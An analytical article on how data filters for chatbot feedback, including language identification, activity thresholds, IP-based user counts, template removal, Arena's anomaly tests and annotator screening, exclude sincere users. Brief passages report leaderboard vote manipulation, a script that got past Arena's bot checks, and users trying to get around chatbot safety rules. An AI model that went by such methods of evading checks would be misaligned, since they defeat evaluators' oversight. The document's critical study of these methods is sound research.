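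The 14% was for Svarah, a collection of Indian-accented English. A program for Indian languages described in *Anuvani-LID* (2026) misidentified 40% of the same utterances as being in an Indian language. That is still a high error rate, but the difference shows that the rate depends heavily on the program used.

These figures matter for developers who collect feedback through voice assistants, but they don't apply to typed text, which has no accent. Jin and colleagues quote a WildChat user who writes "how begin conversation with girl that i like" and then "teach me speak english". These messages use standard words in nonstandard grammar, and letter patterns depend much more on words than on grammar. Second-language writers therefore probably pass text filters fairly often, unless they also mix in their first language. Someone would have to measure this on chats to be certain.

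### Exclusion on purpose and by mistake

An English-only filter excludes people who write in another language, as the developer intended. It also excludes people who write English that the program doesn't recognize or that a strict check rejects for containing a foreign phrase, although the developer presumably wanted their feedback.

The deliberate exclusion of other languages is much larger than the mistaken exclusion of English. Suh and colleagues' language filter deliberately excluded about half of the conversations that reached it. Judging by the results for longer tweets, the mistakes probably affect a few percent of English conversations or less. They are harder to see, because the rejected English conversations are counted as "not English". Finding them requires someone to read a sample of what the filter removed, as Blodgett, Green and O'Connor did.

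The remedies also differ. A better classifier, a longer text sample or a more tolerant definition of English can reduce the mistakes, but a person who writes in Portuguese would still be excluded.

Language filters can also mistakenly admit text in languages they are meant to exclude. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used langid.py to remove stray English from their collection, but had to exempt text in Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and three other languages because the program mistook too much of it for English. An English-only dataset may therefore contain some feedback in these languages, which a reward model will treat as unusual English.

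### Do preferences differ between languages?

Deliberately excluding feedback in other languages would do little harm if people everywhere preferred the same answers, because English feedback could then substitute for the rest. This is plausible for some qualities, such as correct arithmetic and code that doesn't crash.

Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*. They trained a filter to recognize high-quality text using only English examples. The filter worked on multilingual embeddings, numerical representations that place sentences with similar meanings close together whatever their language. Models trained on the French, German and Chinese text it selected improved by 2 to 4%, so an English-based idea of informative writing carried over to those languages.

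Seto and colleagues compared models trained on educational text written in Chinese with models trained on educational English text translated into Chinese. The models trained on original Chinese did better on a Chinese knowledge test, probably because the English text covered some of the topics less. The study was also about selecting training text, and judging whether a text is informative is simpler than judging whether a person likes an answer.

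Other preferences cannot carry over from English because they involve choices that don't exist in English. A German answer must address the reader as "du" or "Sie", and a Japanese answer must use a particular level of politeness. English feedback doesn't show which form users want, or whether an answer in Hindi sounds natural or translated.

Preferences about length, directness, warmth and caution fall in between, as they exist in every language but may differ in strength. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as helpful, intrusive or polite may vary substantially between languages and cultures, and that their data probably reflect mostly Western norms, but they did not measure this.

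The public PRISM dataset of 2024 records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Nearly all of the conversations are in English. Meta's Community Alignment dataset of 2025, also public, has almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages by annotators in five countries. Before collecting it, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models.

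That result is a good reason to collect feedback from more kinds of people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language. French and American annotators differ in country, culture and language, and some of the variation is between people in the same country. PRISM shows that a developer can collect feedback from people in many countries using only English. But these people are comfortable writing English, and they may resemble American users more than their neighbors do. A cleaner test would train one reward model on English feedback and another on feedback in, say, Spanish, then compare how well each predicts the choices of Spanish speakers.

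Suppose that 60% of English speakers prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, but only 30% of Spanish speakers do. If a filter removes the Spanish feedback, a reward model trained only on the English feedback gives blunt answers the higher score. If it scores Spanish answers the same way, 70% of Spanish speakers get the answer they like less. Keeping the Spanish feedback can prevent this without changing the English scores, because a reward model also processes the prompt and can learn a different pattern for each language.

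### The reasons for keeping only English

Some researchers say that their study is about English. This is legitimate if their conclusions are also about English. Such a study can show that English-writing users prefer longer answers, but not that users in general do. It also does not justify training a company's multilingual product on English feedback alone.

A stronger reason is that researchers can't check data they can't read. Zhang and colleagues relied on three annotators to judge thousands of inferences about users, and they would have needed new annotators for each language to repeat this in twenty languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues show that recruiting such people is possible but hard. More than eighty people contributed labels, largely in return for co-authorship, but many languages had only one volunteer, and a second person labeled only 12.9% of the lines. A small research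 team can reasonably decide that this is too much work. A company that sells its assistant in a language has a weaker excuse, because it needs people who can read that language anyway to know whether the product works.

The best technical argument for language restrictions is that the automated tools are weaker in other languages. Pipelines like Jin and colleagues' rely on language models at every step. If the models perform poorly in a language, mistakes at one step carry into the next, and the resulting preference pairs may be worse than none. GPT-5's low scores at identifying African languages suggest that the concern is real, although judging an answer in a language is a different task.

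But the strength of this argument depends on the language, so developers need to test it in each one. It may justify leaving out Shona for now. It is much less convincing for Spanish or French, which have plenty of training text, and Peng and colleagues kept Chinese alongside English when they built their reward model. The argument is also partly circular, because reward models stay weak in a language for as long as developers discard the feedback that could improve them. A developer who doesn't trust the automated scores in a language can still store the feedback, have speakers check a sample, and use what proves reliable.

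## Activity thresholds and the demand for usable feedback

Unlike a language filter, which depends on what people write, an activity threshold depends only on how much they use a service. It keeps people above a minimum, below a maximum, or both. Jin and colleagues, for example, set a minimum of 3 conversations to have enough history for a persona and a maximum of 100 to exclude scripts. Neither limit is based on the feedback itself, so each works only as well as the amount of use predicts the quality of feedback.

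### How a minimum widens differences in use

Take two groups of equal size, one of which uses a chatbot twice as much as the other. If the number of conversations per person follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the probability that someone has exactly k conversations is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where m is the group's average. A minimum of three removes everyone with zero, one or two conversations, which leaves a share of 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2). With an average of four conversations, 76% of the group passes. With an average of two, 32% does. A twofold difference in use has become a 2.4-fold difference in the number of people whose feedback counts.

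The gap is wider still in conversations, because the people who pass in the first group also have more conversations each. Higher minimums quickly make it worse:

| Minimum | Pass rate, average of 4 | Pass rate, average of 2 | Ratio of people kept | Ratio of conversations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 86% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 76% | 32% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 37% | 5% | 7.0 | 7.9 |

These figures assume that everyone in a group has the same underlying rate of use, but real use is more uneven. Under a geometric distribution, where small counts are the most common and a few people have very large ones, the same averages give pass rates of 51% and 30%, a 1.7-fold gap. The size of the effect depends on how use is distributed, but the less active group loses a larger share of its people in both cases.

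A user's activity count also depends on when they started. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Early adopters were disproportionately male, but the gender gap has since narrowed dramatically, and growth has been faster in lower-income countries. Newcomers have had less time to accumulate activity, so if they use the product at about the same rate as earlier users did, a minimum activity threshold will keep the feedback data weighted toward early adopters for some time after the user base has changed.

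A minimum activity requirement may also select for satisfied users. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant used by Google's developers. They included only people with more than ten requests in nine weeks, a threshold based on the median, to avoid noise from newcomers who were trying it out with greetings. They then compared the tone of each person's prompts in one four-week period with whether that person came back in the next. The people who did not return had been more negative, but the correlation was weak (0.15) and doesn't show why they left. The threshold may have hidden part of the relationship, because it excluded any developer who gave up after three useless answers.

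Maximums have a different problem because a fixed total ignores how long someone has been a user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title, analyzed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. That is about 162 per person over three years, or roughly one a week. The average donor would exceed a limit of 100. A few very heavy users may have raised the average, and people who donate their history may be keener than most, but one conversation a week doesn't suggest automation. A limit on conversations per day would be a better test for scripts. If the only worry is that heavy users will dominate the data, a developer can keep a random sample of their conversations instead of discarding them all.

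### When an address stands for a person

In WildChat, these thresholds apply to hashed IP addresses, so the count is right only if each address belongs to one person, and often it doesn't. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare in October 2025, explains that the older and still common type of address allows only 4.3 billion combinations. Internet providers have run out of new ones, so many of them put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single address. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

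Sharing of IP addresses is most common where addresses are scarce. North American and European organizations received the largest blocks decades ago, while much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia now relies on shared addresses. African providers also put more customers behind each address. Mobile networks, which people in developing regions depend on heavily, often share addresses too. A filter that treats each address as one person will therefore make more mistakes about a phone user in Lagos than about someone with home broadband in Toronto.

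An upper limit on activity can exclude people who share an address, because their combined activity looks automated. If 30 people share an address and average four conversations each, the address averages 120, and under the Poisson model it will exceed a limit of 100 more than 95% of the time. The filter then discards all 30 light users. This can easily happen in practice, since the addresses that Hicke and Tomlinson removed from WildChat as probable shared networks averaged about 218 conversations each.

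Giotsas and Fayed found a similar mistake on ordinary websites. The typical shared address had about the same proportion of automated traffic as the typical unshared one (medians of 4.8% and 4.7%), and the mean was lower for shared addresses (7% against 13.1%). Yet website owners limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often as traffic from unshared ones. Some unshared addresses carried only automated traffic, while most shared ones stayed below 15%. High volume from a shared address therefore usually means that many people are using it.

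When people share an identifier, they can pass the minimum activity threshold together even though each should fail it alone. Three strangers with one conversation each are counted as one user with three, and a persona based on those conversations doesn't describe any of them. A family sharing one phone causes the same problem, and a login doesn't help because everyone uses the same account.

Splitting one person into several users has the opposite effect. This can happen even to people who use a single connection, because providers sometimes reassign addresses. Someone who averages four conversations, divided evenly between two addresses, counts as two users who average two each. The chance that at least one of them reaches three conversations is 54%, compared with 76% for the undivided person. If only one passes, the filter still discards the person's conversations from the other address.

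Users can be identified somewhat better. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier that distinguished shared addresses, privacy services and single-customer addresses with 98% accuracy, but it relied heavily on the behavior of neighboring addresses, and hashing hides which addresses are neighbors. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) notes that WildChat includes request headers, which normally identify the browser and device. Grouping conversations by both address and header would separate many people on a shared network. It would also count a person who uses a phone and a laptop as two users, so it makes more sense for a maximum activity threshold than for a minimum.

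### Most people give no feedback

Few users comment on an answer, so most of the filtering happens before a developer applies any rule. The share who do comment depends on what counts as feedback.

| Source | What counted as feedback | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A heart on a message | 0.1% of messages |
| Nam and colleagues | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns |
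| Shi and colleagues | Satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the text, according to GPT-4 | 5.7% of utterances in WildChat conversations with several turns |
| Nam and colleagues | A positive or negative tone in the next prompt | About 8% of turns |
| Jin and colleagues | Praise, or a retry that adds information | 38% of follow-up messages |
| Liu and colleagues | Any praise, correction, rephrasing or request for clarification, according to human readers | 92% of follow-up messages in 34 WildChat conversations |

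The third row comes from *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which turned users' complaints into preference pairs. The last figure is so high partly because its definition is broad and partly because a few long conversations supplied about half of the messages. But the table shows that people react to answers far more often than they press a button. The table also leaves out everyone who asked one question and left. In Nam and colleagues' data, a third of conversations had only one message from the user.

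Most of the feedback people express is negative. Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), a researcher read 223 conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback, only nine positive. Users can get a better answer by correcting the model but gain nothing by praising it, and Jin and colleagues observe that satisfied users often just end the conversation.

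Users probably press feedback buttons mostly when an answer is notably good or bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, raises this possibility and warns that people who click thumbs are a self-selected group. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, call such data missing not at random, which means that whether a rating exists depends on what it is supposed to measure. They cite a commercial system whose ratings suggested that 34% of answers were good, while the estimated true figure was 83%.

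If 83% of users are satisfied but only 34% of ratings are positive, a dissatisfied user must be about nine and a half times as likely to leave a rating as a satisfied one. That is plausible, but the 83% comes from a statistical correction, and nobody directly asked the users who left no rating.

Liu and colleagues studied what prompts users to give written feedback. Refusals were a minor cause, since the chatbots refused fewer than 3% of requests and did so no more often before a complaint than at other times. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the team read them, they found users thanking the model for answering something it should have refused. In data from Chatbot Arena, many of these users were trying to get around the safety rules. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise were also the clearest and most demanding on average, so much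 of the praise was probably deserved.

### Who can give "meaningful" feedback

Jin and colleagues require that a language model classify a user's feedback as meaningful. This makes sense for a pipeline that rewrites answers to address complaints, but it favors people who complain explicitly and can put their complaints into words.

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users, 11 of them experienced people from technology companies and universities. Most said they repeated or rephrased a request that had failed. Others started a new conversation, tried a different chatbot, or accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves. Several knew what was wrong but struggled to explain it. The five inexperienced participants, who included teachers, retired people and domestic workers, were especially likely to give up, and most hadn't known they could give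 feedback.

People's reactions to a bad answer look different in the logs. A rephrased request is visible, though a model may misclassify it as repetition. A restart appears as the first message of a new conversation, with nothing to connect it to the failure. Switching to a competitor leaves no trace, and a person who puts up with a bad answer looks the same as one who was happy with it. A filter for meaningful feedback will therefore mostly keep feedback from people who stay and argue.

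Jin and colleagues' examples show that feedback can be hard to distinguish from other messages. One user, whose English is shaky, asks for prompts for designing phone wallpaper, then repeats the request with the word "Best" added. The team acknowledges that this signals dissatisfaction, but classes it as a retry without feedback because it offers no guidance. Another user asks about the meaning of hoods in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see them. The team counts the second message as feedback, although it could just as well be a new question. If the model that selected users applied similar standards, it favored users who wrote elaborately over those who were clearly displeased.

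Such models also miss a lot of feedback. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini search whole conversations for it. The model found 35.9% of what human readers had marked, and 61.1% of what it flagged was correct. Newer models should do better, but they may still have trouble with faults they don't recognize themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model choose between a corrected answer and an uncorrected one. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could also fix the fault unaided, and 72.2% when it could fix the fault only with the user's feedback. That experiment tested judgments of answers, but a model that doesn't recognize a fault seems likely to undervalue a complaint about it too.

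Users can give useful feedback without offering a solution or even knowing the right answer. In a separate mathematics experiment, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without explaining how to fix it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Real complaints are usually less precise than "Step 3 seems incomplete", so this is not evidence that just saying "wrong" would work as well.

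Developers can also make feedback easier to give. Sharma and colleagues built a chat interface with six aids for users who struggle to give feedback and tested it with 20 people. The participants gave more frequent and better feedback than they did in ChatGPT. The feedback habits that a filter attributes to the user therefore depend partly on the product.

### Can a developer learn a preference from one message?

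Defenders of these rules usually argue that a single message reveals too little about a person, and for personalized training they are largely right. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to check traits that a model had inferred from conversations. Of the 1,225 traits the annotators doubted or rejected, 53.9% were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French".

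However, the real users in that study had already passed a minimum of three conversations and more than 15 messages, so the minimum had not prevented the problem. Checking the evidence for each trait did help. In a small test on 250 traits, a second model flagged unsupported ones for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. One message that says "I'm a vegetarian" is better evidence of a lasting preference than ten conversations about spreadsheets, and checking the evidence can reveal this difference, which counting conversations would miss.

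The defense is much weaker for general training. A general reward model has to predict what people prefer on the whole, and it can learn this from many strangers who each give one opinion. Repeated opinions from the same person are actually worth less, because they tend to agree with each other. If n votes come from people who cast k votes each, and ρ is the correlation between votes by the same person, the votes carry about as much information as

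n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, 100 votes from ten people are worth only about 27 votes from 27 different people. This is one likely reason why Jin and colleagues, like Peng and colleagues, got better models from more users with the same amount of data.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on follow-up messages without any user histories or personas. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the original answer, their method compares how likely the model finds it with and without knowledge of the user's next message:

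A = log P(token | conversation, next message) − log P(token | conversation)

Training makes a token more likely if the user's next message raises the model's probability for it, and less likely if the message lowers that probability. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects. With the objection in context, the words after "YES" become less likely, so training discourages them. An unrelated next message hardly changes the probabilities and therefore has little effect. The method thus gives uninformative messages a low weight without a rule about which users are meaningful.

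All four models they trained improved on AlpacaEval 2, the instruction-following test that Jin and colleagues also used, by 0.9 to 8.2 points. The model with the largest gain got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. The gains are good evidence that general training doesn't need a history of each user. They are weaker evidence for using unfiltered data, because the conversations came from Shi and colleagues' collection, which GPT-4 had already searched for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations were also excluded because the user never sent a second message.

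People who send only one message can still contribute their questions if a reward model scores the answers in their place, as in the second version of Jin and colleagues' method. But the model then learns to answer those questions according to other people's preferences.

One good reason to want some history, even for general training, is that a developer can compare a regular user's votes with one another and notice if they look random, but can't tell much from a single vote by a stranger. That uncertainty may justify giving a newcomer's feedback less weight, but it doesn't justify a minimum of three conversations, which gives no weight to feedback from anyone who has had only one or two.

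## Detecting bots, templates and abnormal voters

When an account has a history, a developer can search it for signs that a script is running the account or that the voter isn't reading the answers. These checks are especially important for public rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to show that a small number of coordinated votes can change the order of the models. The usual warning signs are repetition and disagreement with other users, but sincere people also repeat themselves and disagree.

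### Repeated wording

Template removal drops conversations whose wording recurs so often that a developer presumes a script generated them. A common method, used by Suh and colleagues, is to count how often each seven-word sequence in the opening messages occurs across the collection. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with WildChat's English conversations before training a model to imitate users. They then read the most frequent sequences and found several templates, one of which appeared in 81,196 conversations, or 17% of the total.

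It makes sense to act on a template that common, because otherwise a single request would have supplied a sixth of the training conversations. Duplicates also inflate test scores, because a model can do well on a test conversation if it memorized a nearly identical one in training.

Naous and colleagues read the sequences before deleting anything and removed about 20% of the conversations, while Suh and colleagues' automatic limit of 100 occurrences removed 36% from the same release. Reading them matters because some of the difference is probably ordinary English. "Write a cover letter for a job" and "I want you to act as a" both have seven words, but a hundred strangers could type the first independently, while people copy openings like the second from prompt guides.

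Naous and colleagues justify the removal by saying that templates "do not represent natural user interaction". That is a fair reason when the goal is to teach a model how people phrase things, but a weaker one for discarding feedback, because someone who copies a request from a guide still wants a good answer and can tell whether they got one.

Zhang and colleagues looked for repetition within each user's own messages instead. Their detector divides every message into overlapping windows of 120 characters, or roughly twenty words, with a new window starting every 60 characters. It hashes each window and counts how many of the user's messages contain each hash. It labels the account as scripted in either of two cases:

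- The same window occurs in at least eight messages.
- The same window occurs in at least five messages, with "coverage" above 40%. They don't define coverage, but it probably means the share of the user's messages.

Under this reading, someone who sends 12 messages and begins five of them with the same paragraph loses all 12. Someone who sends 400 messages and repeats a paragraph in eight of them loses all 400, although only 2% contain the repetition. The limit of eight doesn't rise with the number of messages a person sends, so regular users become more likely to reach it the longer they stay.

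Sincere users with routine work are most at risk of being filtered out. A teacher may paste the same marking criteria above every essay, and an online seller may reuse instructions for product descriptions. Other people keep a prompt because it works. All these users may give unusually well-informed feedback, because they have watched the model do the same task many times.

People also repeat themselves when an answer fails. Gul and colleagues found that 33.3% of user messages in real WildChat conversations only repeated information the user had already given. Someone who pastes the same long text with each complaint could therefore have their account's feedback discarded on the fifth attempt.

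The detector would also miss some scripts. Its windows start at fixed positions, so a name of varying length before an otherwise identical paragraph usually shifts the text within them and changes the hashes. A message under 120 characters is too short to fill a window. These gaps mattered little to Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to infer facts about people and couldn't learn much from pages of identical instructions. A developer who used the detector to clean feedback would need to check a sample of the removed accounts.

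Capping repeated prompts is gentler than deleting them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since July 2025 Arena has counted how often each exact prompt occurs and kept only a limited number of conversations for the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which discards about 10% of all votes. If Arena chooses which conversations to keep at random, a prompt with 600 votes for one model and 400 for another has less influence on the ranking but keeps roughly the same 60:40 split.

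### Votes that differ from the usual pattern

An anomaly test ignores the wording of prompts and flags a user whose votes differ from the usual pattern. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, published an early one. It compares each new vote with all past votes on the same two models and calculates

p = (1 + number of past votes at least as favorable to the second model) / (1 + number of past votes)

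The p-value is the probability of a vote at least as favorable to the second model as the new voter's, if the new voter is like everyone else. If 20% of past voters preferred the second model and the new voter does too, p is about 0.2.

One unusual vote proves nothing, so the test combines a user's votes by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1928:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

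Small p-values make M large. At five randomly chosen points in a user's first 100 votes, the test compares M with a threshold that rises with the number of votes. The random timing makes the checks harder for a dishonest voter to plan around. A setting called α limits the share of ordinary users that the test should flag by mistake over all five checks. At an α of 0.1, that limit is 10%.

At that setting, the threshold is about 15 after three votes. To reach it by then, a user must each time choose a model that no more than about 8% of past voters preferred. Someone who keeps choosing models that 20% preferred reaches the threshold at the fifteenth vote. Arena had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users at the time, fewer than three each on average, so the test was of little use for most of them. Unlike activity thresholds, which mostly remove light users, this test is mostly likely to flag heavy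 users.

Under the published formula, a vote for the first model always gets a p-value of 1, because every past vote was at least as favorable to the second model. So only votes for the second model can count against a user, and two people who disagree with the crowd equally often can get different results depending on how the platform numbers the models.

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 users, half of whom they had identified as abnormal. The results at an α of 0.1 were:

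| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal users | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The method's reported true positive rate is 90% and its reported true negative rate is 60–70%, but these figures match the shares of flagged and unflagged users that it classified correctly. Of the 14 flagged users, 13 were abnormal (93%), and of the 36 unflagged users, 24 were normal (67%). The true positive rate is the share of abnormal users that the method flags, which was 13 out of 25, or 52%. The true negative rate is the share of normal users that it leaves unflagged, which was 24 out of 25, or 96%. The method missed more abnormal users than the reported rates suggest and wrongly flagged fewer normal ones.

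The confusion matters because the 93% depends on half of the test group being abnormal. If only 2% of a platform's 10,000 users were abnormal, the test would catch 52% of those 200 people, or 104. It would also flag 4% of the 9,800 ordinary users, or 392. Of the 496 people flagged, 79% would be ordinary.

The 2% is only an assumption, and one mistake among 25 normal users gives a very rough estimate of the error rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 20%. Even if the test wrongly flagged just 1% of normal users, they would still make up about half of the people flagged. A flag from a test like this justifies looking at an account more closely, but not deleting its votes automatically.

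Chiang and colleagues also chose the abnormal users by their prompts, such as a hundred repetitions of "hi" or strings of garbled text. The normal users had ordinary prompts and at least 50 votes. The experiment therefore tested whether people who type nonsense also vote strangely, not how often the method flags people who read the answers carefully and disagree with the majority.

### How a sincere dissenter looks to the test

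The likelihood test proposed by Huang, Nasr and colleagues makes the problem of disagreement easier to see. It uses past votes to estimate how probable each choice is for an ordinary user, then gives the user's whole record a score:

T = −2 × Σ ln P(vote | ordinary user)

Improbable votes raise a user's score. To set the threshold, the program simulates many ordinary users with the same number of votes. It flags the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users score at least as high.

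The design is based on the idea that "benign users will show similar model preferences" and that malicious ones will deviate, for example by voting for particular models more often. But a person who likes short answers will also vote more often for the models that write them.

Suppose that 70% of ordinary users prefer the longer answer in every comparison. One voter sincerely likes brevity and picks the shorter answer 60% of the time, compared with 30% for everybody else. The chance that the test flags this voter depends on how many votes they cast:

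| Votes cast | Votes for the shorter answer that trigger a flag | Chance of flagging an ordinary voter | Chance of flagging the dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 or more | 0.2% | 17% |
| 20 | 12 or more | 0.5% | 60% |
| 50 | 24 or more | 0.6% | 97% |
| 100 | 42 or more | 0.7% | More than 99.9% |

As votes accumulate, the ordinary voter's risk of exclusion stays below 1%, while the dissenter's exclusion becomes almost certain. The dissenter would have been less likely to be excluded after casting only ten votes. More votes make the test better at detecting a difference from the average user, but it doesn't measure whether the voter is honest.

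In the simulations, the test caught crude attackers but missed those who took care to vote like ordinary users. A manipulator can therefore do better on the test than a sincere dissenter, who could pass only by voting against their own opinion.

A test for abnormal voters may wrongly flag people who share a less common language. In January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and every other language had less than 2%. A model that most people prefer may write clumsy Russian, so Russian speakers have good reason to vote against it. If the test bases its estimates on everyone's votes, those users will look abnormal. Comparing them with other people who asked in Russian would reduce the problem, although less common languages may have too few past votes for a reliable comparison.

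Leaving careless votes in the data can distort model rankings. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of 55,000 public Arena votes with random ones, and two of the three models they examined moved five places. However, they doubt that anyone can reliably tell a careless vote from an honest one on an open-ended question. Four committed students with clear instructions and unlimited time agreed little more than chance would predict when they rated answers to such questions.

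Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that votes which split on matters of taste are not noise, because they show that the models are about equally good. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 people voted for answer A and 40 for B, for a score gap of 0.41. Suppose 40 of the 100 had no clear preference and split evenly. Without their votes, 40 for A and 20 for B remain, and the gap grows to ln(40/20), or 0.69. If the undecided voters hadn't read the answers, 0.69 is the better estimate. If they had read both and found them equally good, removing their votes exaggerates A's advantage. The votes are identical in the two cases, so the developer needs other evidence to distinguish them, such as reading time or a short written reason.

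### Access checks

A platform can also try to stop abnormal users before they vote. The usual means are logins, limits on how much each user can do, and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles or background checks meant to tell people from programs. Huang, Nasr and colleagues treat these as ways to make manipulation expensive. If an attacker needs N actions and each account allows m, then apart from a fixed set-up cost

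cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action

A login raises the price of an account, a limit lowers m, and a CAPTCHA for every vote raises the price of an action. Sincere users need only one account and usually already have the email address or phone number it requires, so a login takes most of them almost no effort.

For some people, the main drawback of a login is the loss of privacy. Someone who asks about an illness or a divorce may not want a phone number attached to the question. Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people may use Arena differently without anonymity. The login could change which questions people ask as well as who votes.

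Other checks are likely to deter other people. A blind visitor can't pass a picture puzzle unless the site offers an alternative. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2024 that Arena also limited the number of daily votes from each IP address, so people who share an address share its limit. This affects the mobile users discussed above and customers of VPNs, services that replace their users' own addresses with a smaller number of shared ones. Huang, Nasr and colleagues measured how many malicious votes it takes to catch an attacker but didn't count the sincere people each defense turns away, so their results can't show how large these losses are.

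Huang, Nasr and colleagues want the vote limit to restrict honest users as little as possible, but suggest the median user's activity as one simple option. Up to half of honest users do more than that. The limit is still milder than an anomaly test, because the platform discards only a person's extra votes. It also stops a few enthusiasts from dominating the data.

They also propose rejecting or down-weighting any prompt that someone has used before. This would force an attacker to keep writing new prompts, but it would also reduce the influence of everyone who asks a common question.

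Access checks don't always stop bots. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a script to send 100 questions to Arena and vote on the answers, and it got past both of the site's bot checks. The script voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking. Arena has had two years to improve its defenses, so this is poor evidence about the current site. But it shows that a platform can't assume votes are human just because the voters passed a check.

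When an anomaly test treats each IP address as one person, the votes from an office full of people can look like those of one erratic voter. Logins mostly solve this problem, which gives them a clear advantage over the alternatives. A platform could get much of the benefit without requiring logins by accepting anonymous votes and giving them less weight.

### What Arena discloses

Arena publishes far more about how it treats models than about how it treats voters. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking and must then stay available for at least 30 days. At least 20% of comparisons must be between publicly available models. Arena does not state, in this policy or in the version it last updated in April 2026, which votes it drops.

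Besides the cap on repeated prompts, Arena says in its changelog that it removes conversations in which users try to find out which model is answering. These account for less than 4% of votes. The purpose is to keep the comparison anonymous, though a curious newcomer might also ask the question Arena gives as an example, "What is your name?"

In September 2025, Arena added a filter for users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns" to remove votes that are "arbitrary, rather than based on the quality of the responses". In the entry, Arena doesn't name the test or the threshold, say how many users the filter removed, or explain how it separates careless voters from people with unusual tastes. A published threshold would help manipulators stay below it, which may justify keeping some details secret, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of people removed or the languages they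 wrote in.

In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently and reported that the rankings hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring for people who only want to know which model is ahead, but less so for a developer who trains on the votes, because filtering can remove a small group's preferences from the data without changing the overall order of the models.

Arena's policy says anyone can audit the leaderboard using public data. But Arena releases only a fraction of its data, and the policy doesn't say whether that fraction includes the votes its filters dropped. If it doesn't, outsiders can recalculate the scores from the remaining votes but can't check whether the removed votes came from bots, careless voters or sincere dissenters.

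## Removing paid annotators who disagree or contradict themselves

A developer can learn far more about paid annotators than Arena can about its voters, because the developer can choose whom to hire, give several people the same item, and ask one person the same question twice. This allows better checks than the anomaly tests on public votes, but developers still usually treat disagreement with colleagues as a sign of bad work when they score annotators.

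### Hiring for agreement

Some of this selection happens during hiring. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, is the best-documented case. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had candidates flag sensitive text and rank model answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers' labels on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI asked about cultural groups to bring in some variety, since it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

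Some kind of test makes sense, since a person who can't recognize an abusive message would be poorly suited to this work. But a test of agreement on rankings also favors people who share the researchers' taste. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's screening with Anthropic's early approach, which largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

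Data from Google suggest how demanding a 75% cutoff could be. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations from a deliberately diverse group of Americans and compared them with labels from in-house safety experts. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. An annotator who always sided with the majority would have agreed with the experts 66% of the time and failed a 75% cutoff. Agreement would probably be higher on everyday conversations, since these came from people trying to provoke the chatbot. Still, screening annotators by their agreement with the experts would have favored those who were stricter than most of the public.

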